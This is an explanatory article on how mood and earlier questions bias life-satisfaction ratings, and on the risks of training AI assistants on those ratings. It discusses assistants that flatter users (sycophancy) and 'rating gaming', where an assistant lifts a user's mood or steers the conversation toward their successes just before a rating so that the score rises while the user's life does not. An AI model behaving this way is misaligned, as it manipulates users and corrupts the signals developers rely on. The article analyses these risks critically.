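# Mood and Context Effects on Life-Satisfaction Ratings Used to Train AI Assistants

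## What is a wellbeing rating, and why train an assistant on it?

A wellbeing rating is a number a person gives to describe how well their life is going or how they feel. Governments collect these ratings in household surveys, psychologists collect them in experiments, and companies that make AI assistants have begun to collect them from users. Some researchers want to train assistants on such measures, but a rating can change for reasons that have little to do with the person's life.

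Suppose a user spends twenty minutes with an assistant redrafting a job application and ends up with a good draft. They then see a question on the screen about how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, from 0 to 10, and pick 8. Part of that 8 reflects circumstances that will still hold next month, such as their health, marriage and housing. Part may reflect relief at having finished, and part may come from having just seen their career described in the most flattering way. If the developer treats the 8 as a mark for the assistant's work, all of these parts count equally.

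### The instruments

The question in that box is the most common measure of wellbeing. It is a single question about life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of their life. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, recommends a scale from 0 to 10 with labels only at the two ends, such as "not at all satisfied" and "completely satisfied". By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries, which are mostly rich, had a life-satisfaction question in a nationally representative household survey.

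Psychologists often prefer the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985. It consists of five statements, including "I am satisfied with my life" and "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, so totals run from 5 to 35. On the University of Connecticut's copy of the *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024), 20 counts as neutral and 31 or more as "extremely satisfied". According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*, the statements have no time frame, so respondents decide how much of their life to consider. Five items give a steadier score than one because careless errors on separate items partly cancel out, but the effects of a good mood may not, since it can push all five answers in the same direction.

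The Cantril ladder is a survey question named after the American psychologist Hadley Cantril. People imagine a ladder numbered from 0 to 10, with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst possible at the bottom, and choose the step they stand on now. The *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by their average answer. A momentary happiness item is a question about how happy someone feels right now, which researchers can put to the same person several times a day by phone.

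The first three instruments measure evaluative wellbeing, which is how people judge their life as a whole. The last one measures experienced wellbeing, which is how people feel from moment to moment or felt during a given day. The two can differ, as when the parent of a newborn has a string of miserable nights but still rates their life a 9. The OECD recommends asking about feelings over the past 24 hours or less, because memory distorts reports about longer periods. It also recognises eudaimonia, the sense that one is living well and doing worthwhile things. The short set of questions in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) covers all three kinds of wellbeing.

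### How a reward shapes an assistant

The language model behind an AI assistant contains billions of adjustable numbers that determine which words it produces. During one stage of training, the model writes many responses, each response receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm slightly changes the numbers to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model's resulting pattern of behaviour is called its policy. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. A second model commonly learns to predict these choices, and can then score far more responses than people could read. The algorithm has no access to the reasons behind a score, so if sound advice and warm agreement both score highly, it strengthens both.

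This works well when a user can judge the result on the spot, as with code that either runs or fails, but less well for advice about life. In *Position*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting reply, that the other person is probably just busy, wins each comparison, and there may be nothing wrong with it on any one evening. Repeated over weeks, it can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation, but no single comparison penalises it. Anderson and colleagues call such unjustified agreement sycophancy, and they expect it wherever approval is the reward. They cite experiments in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on the system and less inclined to act for the good of others.

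Users do not reliably notice the problem. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that the assistant had taken over a user's beliefs, values or decisions. Conversations with the potential for severe cases were rare, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 depending on the domain. But users tended to view the potentially disempowering exchanges favourably, so rewarding an assistant for their approval would have encouraged more of them.

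A wellbeing rating looks like a natural replacement because it concerns the person's life rather than the last reply. It also lets people judge their own lives, where a developer might otherwise impose its own idea of a good life. The ratings are informative too, since the OECD's review of the evidence links them to people's later health, education and success at work.

### The proposal for a wellbeing mode

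Anderson and colleagues would leave the ordinary assistant as it is for summaries and code. They want providers to also offer at least one widely accessible mode that is trained for long-term wellbeing and that users can choose to turn on. Users would also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

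Success in this mode would mean outcomes such as less regret, steady progress towards a goal or a better relationship, which appear only after the conversation has ended. Developers would therefore follow up days or weeks later with users who had agreed to it. Anderson and colleagues want these follow-ups to be used first for evaluation, and for training only once researchers have validated them. They name the Satisfaction With Life Scale as a suitable instrument, but only for study-level evaluation, which compares groups of users. They do not propose using each person's life-satisfaction score directly as a training signal. Still, a follow-up that works well in evaluation is an obvious candidate for a reward, and a 0-to-10 question is about the simplest follow-up there is.

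Delay brings a technical problem known as credit assignment. A user who answers three weeks later may have had forty conversations in the meantime, along with a cold and a pay rise, and the training process has to work out which conversation, if any, deserves the credit. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of signal at rising cost:

- The cheapest scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, for instance whether it helps the user to live with uncertainty. Researchers would still have to show that these features go with better outcomes.
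- A dearer option is a model that predicts, from the first part of a conversation, how things will turn out. Its predictions then serve as intermediate rewards.
- The most expensive is to compare whole courses of conversation and prefer those that end in less regret or greater clarity, which requires gathering outcomes over time.

Anderson and colleagues point to potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999, for the intermediate rewards. Let Φ(s) be the predicted outcome at stage s of a conversation. When the conversation moves from s to the next stage s′, the training process adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is a discount factor at or just below 1. Over a whole conversation, the predictions for the middle stages cancel out, so the additions speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that shaping helps with credit assignment but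 does nothing to specify the right objective. If the final outcome is a rating that rises with a pleasant mood, shaping will help the assistant learn to improve people's moods.

Anderson and colleagues also address the objection that long-term measurement is too noisy and too intrusive to train on. They concede that follow-ups can be biased and sparse, and that collecting them on a large scale could encourage surveillance. They reply that developers already optimise for engagement and retention, which can shape users' lives over the long run, and that nobody audits the effect. They argue that it would be better for developers to collect a minimal set of outcomes from people who have opted in, protect privacy by design, and state openly how they use the data.

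A noisy measure of wellbeing can be more useful than a precise measure of something else, and random noise averages out over enough users. But if the assistant can influence the answer, the error is biased in whichever direction training rewards, and a larger sample does not remove that bias. Anderson and colleagues list manipulation among the failures that training should explicitly limit, but they do not work out how to recognise it in a follow-up score.

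### What developers already measure

Developers have started to gather the kind of data such a scheme would need. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) came out of a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab that included a controlled trial. Makers of smaller products also collect ratings, including the maker of Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) drew on brief questionnaires that Ash users could fill in inside the app every two weeks, starting with their first session. The researchers used single questions to keep completion rates up, and analysed only people who had answered both at the start and in week four. This resembles the case of the job applicant, since the questions appear in the same app as the conversation.

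Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, is the study most directly relevant to life satisfaction. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to records of their Claude use. The survey measured life satisfaction, people's sense of their own capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the 47-page report, says 70% of respondents thought their life was going well or very well, roughly in line with the general public in the World Values Survey.

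All four measures were more closely related to how deliberately people used AI than to how much they used Claude's ordinary chat service, which had almost no relation to any of them. The correlation with deliberate use was 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. The correlation with life satisfaction is small, accounting for about 3% of the differences between people. It also weakened once the researchers adjusted for some people's habit of giving high marks to everything, so part of the link came from how people fill in questionnaires.

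The only statistically significant change over the six months was in the capability score, which fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among 18- to 24-year-olds it fell by 0.27. Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the drop. Anthropic pointed out that many young people start a course or a job in September, which might account for some of it. The study had no comparison group of people who do not use Claude. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, adds that only 28% of the March group answered the second survey and that Anthropic wrote its own questions. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that using validated measures would have been "fairly easy".

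Even with two rounds of answers and full usage records, a company could not tell whether its assistant had changed the scores, and it said so. Training on such scores makes whatever the assistant did before a high score more likely, whether or not it caused the score.

The public record contains much more evidence of developers measuring wellbeing than of them training on it. On its page *Societal Impacts*, Anthropic describes turning research on users into changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. In a study of people who ask Claude for guidance, Anthropic explained how its findings on sycophancy had shaped the training of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. This influence on training is less direct than using wellbeing ratings as a reward. Researchers can learn that a model flatters people and train it to stop without giving the algorithm any user's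 rating. No developer appears to have said that it trains an assistant on life-satisfaction ratings, but companies publish little about the exact signals they use, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

In a middle case, a developer might build several versions of an assistant and release the one whose users report the highest wellbeing. This would select for high ratings and carry some of the same risks, even though no rating had served as a reward. A developer who uses follow-ups "only for evaluation" could still do this.

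### An equation for the rating

A simple equation keeps the ingredients of a rating apart:

R = L + aM + bC + e

R is the rating. L is the person's considered judgement of their life, the answer they would stand by after thinking it over on an ordinary day. M is momentary mood, with zero as the person's usual mood. C is what the context has brought to mind, positive when it makes their life look better and negative when it makes it look worse. The weights a and b are the number of points that one unit of M and one unit of C, respectively, add to the rating, and e is random error.

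Suppose, using invented figures, that the job applicant's L is 7, that relief makes M 1, and that the polished career history makes C 1. If a is 0.5, b is 0.3 and the random error is 0.2, the rating is 8. To limit the C term, the OECD advises survey designers to put wellbeing questions near the start, and never straight after questions that stir strong emotions or bring income or social rank to mind. Putting a rating box at the end of a personal conversation goes against this advice.

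Rating gaming means raising M or C while L stays put. An assistant could do it with a compliment just before the box appears, or by steering the last few minutes towards the user's successes. It would need no intention to deceive. If one policy happens to end conversations on such a note and another does not, the average difference in their rewards is

ΔR = ΔL + aΔM + bΔC

where Δ stands for the difference between the two policies. The random error has dropped out, because it averages to zero over many users, and the other terms remain. Most conversations can do very little for L. Finding work or repairing a friendship takes months, while a kind sentence can lift someone's mood at once. If a policy raises L by 0.01 points per conversation and adds 0.05 through mood, five-sixths of what training reinforces is mood. Even a small a could therefore matter.

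The equation is a simplification. A better life tends to bring better moods, so M may rise because L has risen, which is not gaming. Some psychologists doubt that people have a settled L at all, and think they put together an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind. And when the question is how happy someone feels right now, M is what the researcher wants to know. For ratings of life as a whole, though, the worry depends on how large a and b are. Famous early experiments suggested that both were large, but several have since replicated poorly.

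## Does a person's mood change how they rate their life?

Few people have a ready answer when asked how satisfied they are with their life as a whole. A careful answer would require considering work, health, family and money and deciding how much each matters, yet people usually reply within seconds. In the early 1980s the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people take a shortcut by treating how they feel as evidence of how their life is going and answering accordingly. Psychologists call this idea mood as information. The more people rely on this shortcut, the larger the weight a in the equation for a rating.

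Judging one's life by one's current mood makes some sense, since a good life tends to bring good moods, but it misleads when the mood comes from something else. In *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) call a feeling "integral" if the thing being judged evokes it and "incidental" if it has nothing to do with that thing. When people rate their lives, pleasure at the thought of their marriage is integral and pleasure at the sunshine is incidental, but the two can feel much the same.

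### The two experiments of 1983

A good mood makes happy memories easier to retrieve, so cheerful people might rate their lives highly because they have thought of more good things about them. Alternatively, they might treat the mood itself as evidence about their life. To separate these explanations, Schwarz and Clore offered some people an outside cause for their mood, a technique known as misattribution. People who treat their mood as evidence should disregard it once they think it came from, say, the room they are sitting in, but people whose low mood has brought back gloomy memories will still have those memories.

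Schwarz and Clore published the results in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. The first experiment involved 61 undergraduates. Twenty years later, in *Mood as Information*, they described how they had staged it. They used a small, dark, soundproofed room where a previous researcher had done hearing experiments on monkeys, and told the students that the study was about memory for sound. They also told some students that earlier participants had felt depressed and tense in the room, and others that earlier participants had felt elated. They told a control group nothing about how earlier participants had felt. The students listened to some piano notes and then had to wait 25 minutes. To fill the time, the experimenter asked them to help develop a questionnaire by describing a happy or a sad event from their lives in great detail. The questions about life satisfaction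 came next, as if they were part of the questionnaire.

Students who had relived a sad event rated their lives lower than students who had relived a happy one. When students had reason to blame the room for their low mood, reliving a sad event no longer lowered their ratings.

In the second experiment, interviewers phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days, pretending to call from out of town. The sunny days were the first two after a long grey spell, and the rainy days fell well into a new spell of low cloud. The interviewers asked some people about their lives without mentioning the weather. They first asked others, "By the way, how's the weather down there?", and told the rest that the study concerned the effect of weather on mood. People who had heard nothing about the weather were much more satisfied with their lives on sunny days. The gap disappeared when the interviewer mentioned the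 weather first. Mentioning it had not changed people's current mood, which the interviewers asked about at the end of the call, but it seems to have changed what people concluded from that mood.

In both experiments, pointing to another cause for people's mood reduced the effect of a bad mood on their life ratings, but not that of a good mood. Schwarz and Clore suggest that people look for an explanation when they feel bad but seldom do when they feel good. If so, a line above the rating box reminding users that a pleasant chat may have lifted their mood might not correct their ratings. But the evidence for this difference comes from small groups. Each experiment combined two moods with three cover stories, making six groups, with about ten students per group in the first experiment and 14 people per group in the second.

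### Dimes, football and a dirty laboratory

More demonstrations followed in 1987. People who found a dime on a photocopier rated their lives higher than those who did not. Germans were more satisfied with their lives after their national football team won a championship match. Students who answered in a pleasant office gave higher ratings than students in a small, overheated laboratory with flickering lights and a bad smell. Researchers well outside psychology have also cited these findings. *Weather Matters; Climate Doesn't*, a paper on weather and wellbeing, cites the dime and a similar study with a free chocolate bar as raising ratings by more than the gift's value could explain.

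Schwarz and Strack built these results into a general model in their 1999 handbook chapter, *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*. In their model, a person judging their whole life first considers whether their present feelings are informative. If they seem to be, the person bases the answer on those feelings alone. If the feelings are faint, or clearly have some other cause, the person recalls a few facts about their life and something to compare it with, relying on whatever comes to mind most easily. They may also adjust the rating to suit the listener before answering aloud.

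According to the model, mood should matter less for narrow questions, because someone asked about their income has a few obvious facts to go on and needs no shortcut. In the football study, match results affected satisfaction with life as a whole but not with work or income, which fits the model. By this reasoning, the single question about life as a whole, which developers would find easiest to use, is also the most easily affected by mood.

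In other experiments in the chapter, people wrote about a happy or sad event from their past, then rated their wellbeing on an 11-point scale. Those who wrote a vivid account gave higher ratings after a happy event (9.1) than after a sad one (7.9). Those who wrote only a few words gave lower ratings after a happy event (6.8) than after a sad one (8.4). Schwarz and Strack explain that a long account revives the old feelings, which then shape people's answers, while a short one only gives people something to compare the present with. Users often tell an assistant about their lives at length, which is closer to writing a vivid account.

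In one study, Canadian adults explained how they had arrived at their life-satisfaction ratings. Current feelings made up 41% to 53% of the reasons they gave, well ahead of past events or comparisons with other people. This is weaker evidence of a mood effect than it looks, because people are often wrong about what has influenced their judgements, and someone who says "I feel good" may as easily be summing up a good life as describing the last hour.

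Even so, Schwarz and Strack did not expect mood to distort survey averages much, because chance events such as finding money or missing a bus affect different respondents in different ways and average out. They made an exception for events that affect a whole country at once, such as a big football match, though the effects of these wear off before a long survey is finished. An assistant that talked to every respondent just before the question would influence answers throughout the survey.

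### Why the early effects were so large

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reviewed the chapter almost line by line in Replication Index's *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*. Schimmack accuses Schwarz and Strack of choosing evidence that suited them, and notes that the most prominent mood studies all came from Schwarz's own research. This is mostly fair, although the chapter also cites supporting experiments by other groups. Schimmack also objects to the word "may". The claim that finding a dime may change how someone rates their life is trivially true, and it leaves open whether such events usually do.

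Some of the evidence was thin. The study of the two rooms had only 22 participants, 12 in one room and 10 in the other. The test statistic that Replication Index quotes for life satisfaction, F(1,20) = 8.02, corresponds to a difference of about 1.2 SD. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 2.1 SD, or from a modest effect to an implausibly large one.

Schimmack mainly argues that the experimenters made mood the easiest thing for participants to base their ratings on. Such a study can show that people are able to use their mood this way, but not how often they do so in an ordinary survey. This is a convincing defence of national statistics, but it is less reassuring about ratings collected at the end of a chat. An assistant that has just spent twenty minutes discussing a user's hopes and worries has also influenced what is on the user's mind, so the situation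 is more like Schwarz's laboratory than a household survey.

*Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) gives two reasons to distrust the size of the early effects. Studies of mood and life satisfaction averaged only 11 people per group, and journals rarely published null results at the time. With two groups of 11, a difference is statistically significant only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so the published studies would have shown very large effects even if the true effect was small.

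The other reason is the size of the published effects. If a sad story lowers a life-satisfaction rating through mood, its effect on the rating is its effect on mood multiplied by the weight people give to mood. Unless people consider only their mood, the rating must therefore move less than the mood does. Yet the published effects on ratings ran from 1 to 2.5 SD, as large as the usual effects of such procedures on mood itself, or larger. Taken at face value, they would mean that a person's marriage, health and job hardly affect the answer.

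### Nine larger experiments

Yap and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in 2017 with far more people. Their nine studies had between 118 and 401 participants each, and 2,046 altogether. Most of the effects were not significant, and the significant ones were much smaller than in the original work. According to Lucas, the pooled effect was around 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the average effect in the original work.

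The non-significant results don't prove that mood makes no difference, because the samples were still too small. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, the largest of the nine studies could have detected a difference of about 0.2 SD, and the smallest could have detected only a difference of nearly 0.4 SD or more. If the true effect is 0.15 SD, most studies of this size will miss it, and researchers will find it only by pooling them. They would need about 700 people in each group to have a good chance of finding it in one study. Lucas concludes that mood has only weak effects on life-satisfaction judgements, which fits these results better than the original claim or the claim that mood has no effect.

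Mood also seems to have little effect on answers to other kinds of questionnaire. The experiments in *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* (2021) put most participants in a good or bad mood, but this had little or no effect on how they described their working conditions, health or personality. There were hints of an effect on a few items, including job satisfaction, though some may be due to chance because so many items were tested. Still, job satisfaction is the item most like life satisfaction, because people answer it with an overall judgment rather than a fact.

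### What the weather studies can settle

Researchers have tested the weather finding on a far larger scale by matching old survey answers to weather records. Feddersen and colleagues used about 90,000 observations from an Australian household survey that returned to the same people repeatedly, so they could compare each person's ratings over time. Lucas and Lawless used answers from almost a million Americans. In both studies, the weather-related difference in ratings was close to zero, contrary to what the 1983 experiment had led people to expect.

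*Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) considered whether several differences between the old study and the new ones could explain why the new ones didn't find the effect. Schwarz and Clore had picked days when the weather was likely to affect people strongly, whereas the Australian survey also covered ordinary days. But in the 1983 data, the gap came from low ratings on rainy days, when the weather was much like that of the days before, rather than from high ratings on the first sunny days. Lucas and Lawless had also looked specifically at days with unusual weather and found no effect.

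Another possibility is that respondents in the long Australian interview had already blamed their mood on something else by the time they reached the question about their lives. Simonsohn replied that the students had also been up for hours before the phone call and had plenty of other things to blame. The Australian life-satisfaction ratings had an SD of 1.52, slightly less than the students' 1.69, so the Australian sample was not too varied for an effect to show.

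Simonsohn also compared the original effect of rain, which was 1.7 points on a 10-point scale (about 1 SD), with the difference between people who had married in the past year and people who had been widowed. That difference was about 1.5 points in other research, which makes a larger effect from rain hard to believe.

Schwarz gave Simonsohn a good reply in a 2013 email. The 1983 study was about how people explain their moods and used weather only as a convenient way to produce them, and the later studies did not measure mood at all. If the weather barely changes how people feel, even a million survey answers cannot show how much feelings change ratings. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, found that temperature, rain and humidity do not seem to shift mood much. People who have noticed the rain may also allow for its effect without being prompted, as the theory would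 predict. Simonsohn accepts that the failed replications do not show that the mood-as-information theory is wrong.

This defence supports the theory but undermines its most famous experiment. If weather has so little effect on mood, it can hardly have changed life satisfaction by 1.7 points through mood, and the 1983 result was probably in large part an accident of a small sample. A tiny effect may still exist. *Can sunshine make you happier* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a very large Chinese study in which people rated their life satisfaction slightly higher on sunnier days. However, the weather studies are of little use for estimating a, and the experiments that changed people's moods directly deserve most of the weight.

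### How much weight does mood get?

The correlation between mood and life satisfaction doesn't show that mood changes how people rate their lives, so experiments are still needed. People with good health and a happy marriage tend to feel better and rate their lives higher, and this would be true even if nobody considered their mood when answering. Following the same people over time removes some of the problem, but losing a job can still lower both mood and life satisfaction at once.

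Eid and Diener measured mood and life satisfaction several times over three months. Lucas reports that mood varied considerably while life satisfaction did not, and that the temporary part of life satisfaction was only weakly related to changes in mood. Real changes in people's lives would tend to strengthen that link, so a strong link would be hard to interpret, but a weak one suggests that the effect of mood itself is small.

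The table compares the experiments with the weather surveys. The figures in the first two rows come from the test statistics and SDs given above.

| Study | People | What was meant to change mood | Effect on life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz and Clore, phone interviews | 84 | Sunny or rainy day | about 1.0 SD |
| Schwarz and colleagues, two rooms | 22 | Pleasant or unpleasant room | about 1.2 SD |
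| Yap and colleagues, nine studies pooled | 2,046 | Experimental mood inductions | about 0.15 SD |
| Feddersen and colleagues | 90,000 observations | Everyday weather | close to 0 |
| Lucas and Lawless | almost 1 million | Everyday weather | close to 0 |

If M is measured in SDs of mood, a is the effect on ratings divided by the effect on mood. Procedures like those in the nine studies tend to shift mood by roughly 1 SD. Assuming these did too, the pooled result gives an a of 0.15 SD. An SD of life satisfaction is about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, so raising someone's mood by 1 SD would add about 0.2 points to their rating.

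With sampling error alone, the pooled effect could be from about 0.06 to 0.24 SD. The procedures may also have shifted mood by more or less than 1 SD. A reasonable range for *a* is therefore 0.05 to 0.3 SD, or roughly 0.1 to 0.45 points. The 0.5 in the invented job-applicant example was a little too high.

An effect of 0.2 points would matter to few users of national surveys, but it could still affect training. In the earlier comparison of two policies, one gained 0.05 points per conversation through mood. If a is 0.2, that gain requires raising the user's mood by a quarter of an SD, and a later section discusses whether chatbots can do this. Nobody could see a 0.05-point difference in a single user's answers. A developer would need around 14,000 ratings per policy to have a good chance of detecting it, which is not many for a popular assistant, and training can reward the difference even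 if nobody has detected it.

A single value of a is also an average over people who may differ considerably. Willroth, John and colleagues, in *Understanding short-term variability in life satisfaction*, propose that people evaluate their lives by different processes, which would explain why daily ups and downs affect some people's ratings more than others'. If so, an assistant that adapts to each user would gain most from cheering up the people who rely on their mood, and a small average value of a would hide this effect. The value of a may also differ between moods. Västfjäll and colleagues describe a hypothesis that a mood affects judgements only once it is noticeable enough, and evidence that people discount strong emotions because they know what caused them. A mild good mood with no obvious cause would then be the most likely to affect a rating.

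## Do earlier questions change how people rate their lives?

Besides mood, the equation for a rating includes C, which stands for whatever the circumstances of asking have brought to mind. The simplest way to study C is to change the order of the questions. If people rate their lives differently when first asked about their love life or the president, the difference is a question-order effect.

### The dating question

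*Priming and communication* (Strack, Martin and Schwarz, 1988) reports experiments with 360 undergraduates. Some students rated their happiness with life in general and then said how many dates they had been on in the past month. Their two answers were unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.01. When other students answered the dating question first, the correlation was 0.66, so dating explained more than 40% of the differences in happiness between them. The usual interpretation is that the dating question made students think about dating, and they then judged their whole life largely by it.

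A higher correlation does not imply a higher average, though this result is often cited as proof that life ratings are easily swayed. Suppose two students would both rate their lives 7 if nobody mentioned dating. After the dating question, the one who has had a good month says 8, and the one who has stayed in every night says 6. Dating now predicts their ratings perfectly, but the average is still 7.

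More generally, let D be how well a person's love life is going, measured in SDs above or below the average, and let k be the number of points each SD adds to the rating after a question about dating. The question changes each person's rating by kD. Since D averages zero, the average rating doesn't change, however large k is. An assistant rewarded for high ratings would therefore gain nothing by asking everyone about dating. It could gain if a topic moved most people's ratings in the same direction, or if it chose a different topic for each user.

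### When people leave a topic out

People do not always carry an earlier topic into their next answer. If a colleague asks how your new job is going and then asks how life is treating you, you will probably talk about something other than the job. The philosopher Paul Grice described the norm behind this, that speakers try to tell listeners something new. Strack and colleagues argued that survey respondents follow the same norm. An earlier question makes a topic easier to recall, but respondents don't use it if they would be repeating themselves.

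In 1991, Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.32 when the relationship question came second and 0.67 when it came first. In another version, the relationship question still came first, but the researchers used a short introduction to tell people they would be asked about both subjects, and the correlation fell to 0.18. People seem to have taken "life as a whole" to mean the rest of their life, since they had already rated their relationship.

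Psychologists call it assimilation when people include the topic of an earlier question in their life rating, and contrast when they set the topic aside and the rating moves the other way. After a question about marriage, someone with an unhappy marriage will give a lower rating than usual if they include the marriage, and a higher one if they leave it out.

### Gallup's political questions

The strongest evidence that earlier questions can change an average rating came about by accident. From January 2008, the polling company Gallup phoned about 1,000 American adults a day and asked them to place themselves on the Cantril ladder. The economist Angus Deaton used the first three years of answers to study the effects of the recession. He explains in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (2012) that some of the movements made no sense. The average fell sharply on Election Day,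 and its largest single change was a rise on 6 April 2009, when the main events were an earthquake in Italy, a new US defence budget and a country music award. National income per head would have had to more than double to produce a rise that large.

The explanation, as Gallup later described, was that it had added political questions for the election year and put them at the start of the interview, just before the ladder. The questions were fairly innocuous, such as which party people identified with, whom they would vote for and how likely they were to vote. From 6 January 2009, Gallup asked a randomly chosen half of each night's sample political questions, while the other half started with the ladder. This continued for three months at 1,000 interviews a day, giving around 45,000 people in each half.

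People who had answered political questions placed themselves about 0.6 points lower on the ladder, a gap too large to be chance in samples this size. On inauguration day, when neither half heard any political questions, the gap was 0.15, which chance could produce with about 500 people in each half. On 6 April, Gallup added a question between the political questions and the ladder, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal life. The gap fell to less than 0.1, and the average rose sharply. A developer who saw a jump like this in users' ratings would probably credit whatever it had changed in the assistant that week.

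Asking one or two questions about politics first lowered the average ladder rating by 0.6 points. According to Deaton, this is only a little less than the effect of becoming unemployed, so three-quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs to lower the average as much. His abstract says the effect "dwarfs" even the worst of the financial crisis. That is somewhat too strong, since he also puts it at about the same size as the fall in the average over the whole of 2008.

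The effect also lasted. About 16 questions after the ladder, mostly on health, Gallup asked people whether they were satisfied with their standard of living. Those who had been asked the political questions first were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say yes. Deaton points to an earlier survey in which an order effect persisted through as many as 101 other questions. But the political questions hardly changed reports about the previous day's emotions. They made no significant difference to how many people reported smiling, enjoyment or happiness, and raised reports of stress by only 1.7 percentage points.

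Gallup revised its 2008 figures, raising the average rating from 6.5 to 6.8 and the share of Americans it classed as "thriving" from 45.1% to 48.9%. It left people's ratings of their expected future lives unchanged. The 0.3-point correction is half the gap in the experiment. The experiment is the better guide to the size of the effect, because Gallup had to estimate the corrected ratings from people's other answers, including those about their standard of living.

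### Who lowered their ratings

The 0.6-point drop is an average across people who reacted very differently. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that asking people about the direction of the country lowered their life evaluation only if they disapproved of that direction. If, hypothetically, three-quarters of respondents disapproved, their ratings would have dropped by about 0.8 points on average. The questions also raised older people's ratings relative to those of the young.

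The random split is weaker evidence for this finding than for the average effect. Gallup knew the opinions only of people it had asked, and people who dislike where the country is heading may already be less satisfied with their lives. Still, the finding helps explain the overall effect. Good and bad answers could cancel out in the dating study, but in early 2009 far more Americans were unhappy with the state of the country than were happy with it, so the political questions reminded most people of something bad.

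Mood is unlikely to be the main reason ratings fell by 0.6 points after people named a party or rated a president. The mood experiments suggest that a one-SD change in mood shifts ratings by about 0.2 points, and by 0.45 at most. For mood alone to explain the drop, the average respondent's mood would have had to fall by more than 1 SD, and probably by 3. More likely, people let their view of the country affect how they rated their lives, or took the ladder question to be partly about life in America. The success of a question that began "Now thinking about your personal life" fits this explanation, because the wording made clear that the interviewer meant their own lives.

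The effect has held up in later work. Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2022) put a question about the country's political atmosphere before a wellbeing question. It affected the ratings of 4,500 people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and of a nationally representative sample of 906. In the larger study, the researchers tried three ways to remove the effect, using extra questions or added text to redirect people's attention. Only one helped, and its success was not reproduced in the national sample. A partial remedy would be hard to detect with 906 people, so this doesn't prove that such remedies fail, but Gallup's quick success looks less dependable than it did in 2009.

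### Studies that found little

Other studies have found much smaller effects. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), in which laboratories in many countries repeated well-known psychology experiments, put the relationship experiment's two questions to 7,460 people. Asking about the relationship first made the correlation slightly weaker, whereas in the original study it made the correlation much stronger.

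| Study | People | Correlation, life as a whole first | Correlation, specific question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strack and colleagues, dating | 360 in all experiments | −0.01 | 0.66 |
| Schwarz, Strack and Mai, relationship | 100 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Klein and colleagues, relationship | 7,460 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Klein and colleagues, only sites where this task came first | 470 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Most of the 7,460 participants had already done other experiments in the same session, which could have blurred the effect of one question. Schwarz, Strack and Mai's participants had answered nothing beforehand. The last row therefore shows only the 470 participants at sites that began with this task. The order of the questions made no difference there, and although the sample is modest, the margin of error excludes an effect as large as the original one. FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in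 Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in a database of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the study.

A 2005 meta-analysis by Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi, which pooled experiments on question order, makes the failure less surprising. According to Schimmack's blog Replication Index, researchers other than Schwarz and Strack had found much weaker order effects, and often none that were statistically reliable. Schimmack is a party to this dispute, but *Many Labs 2* later found the same with far more people. Schimmack and Oishi explain that people judge their lives mainly by things that are always on their minds, such as an unhappy relationship, so they don't need an earlier question to remind them.

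*The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* comes closer to the situation of an assistant that asks for ratings. It used a survey that asked people about their life satisfaction more than once within a single interview, and again over periods of up to four years. The topics discussed between the first and second answers in an interview had only small effects on the second, and it made little difference where in the interview the question came. However, people may remember the number they gave earlier in the interview and repeat it to be consistent. A user who is first asked for a rating at the end of a chat has no earlier number to repeat.

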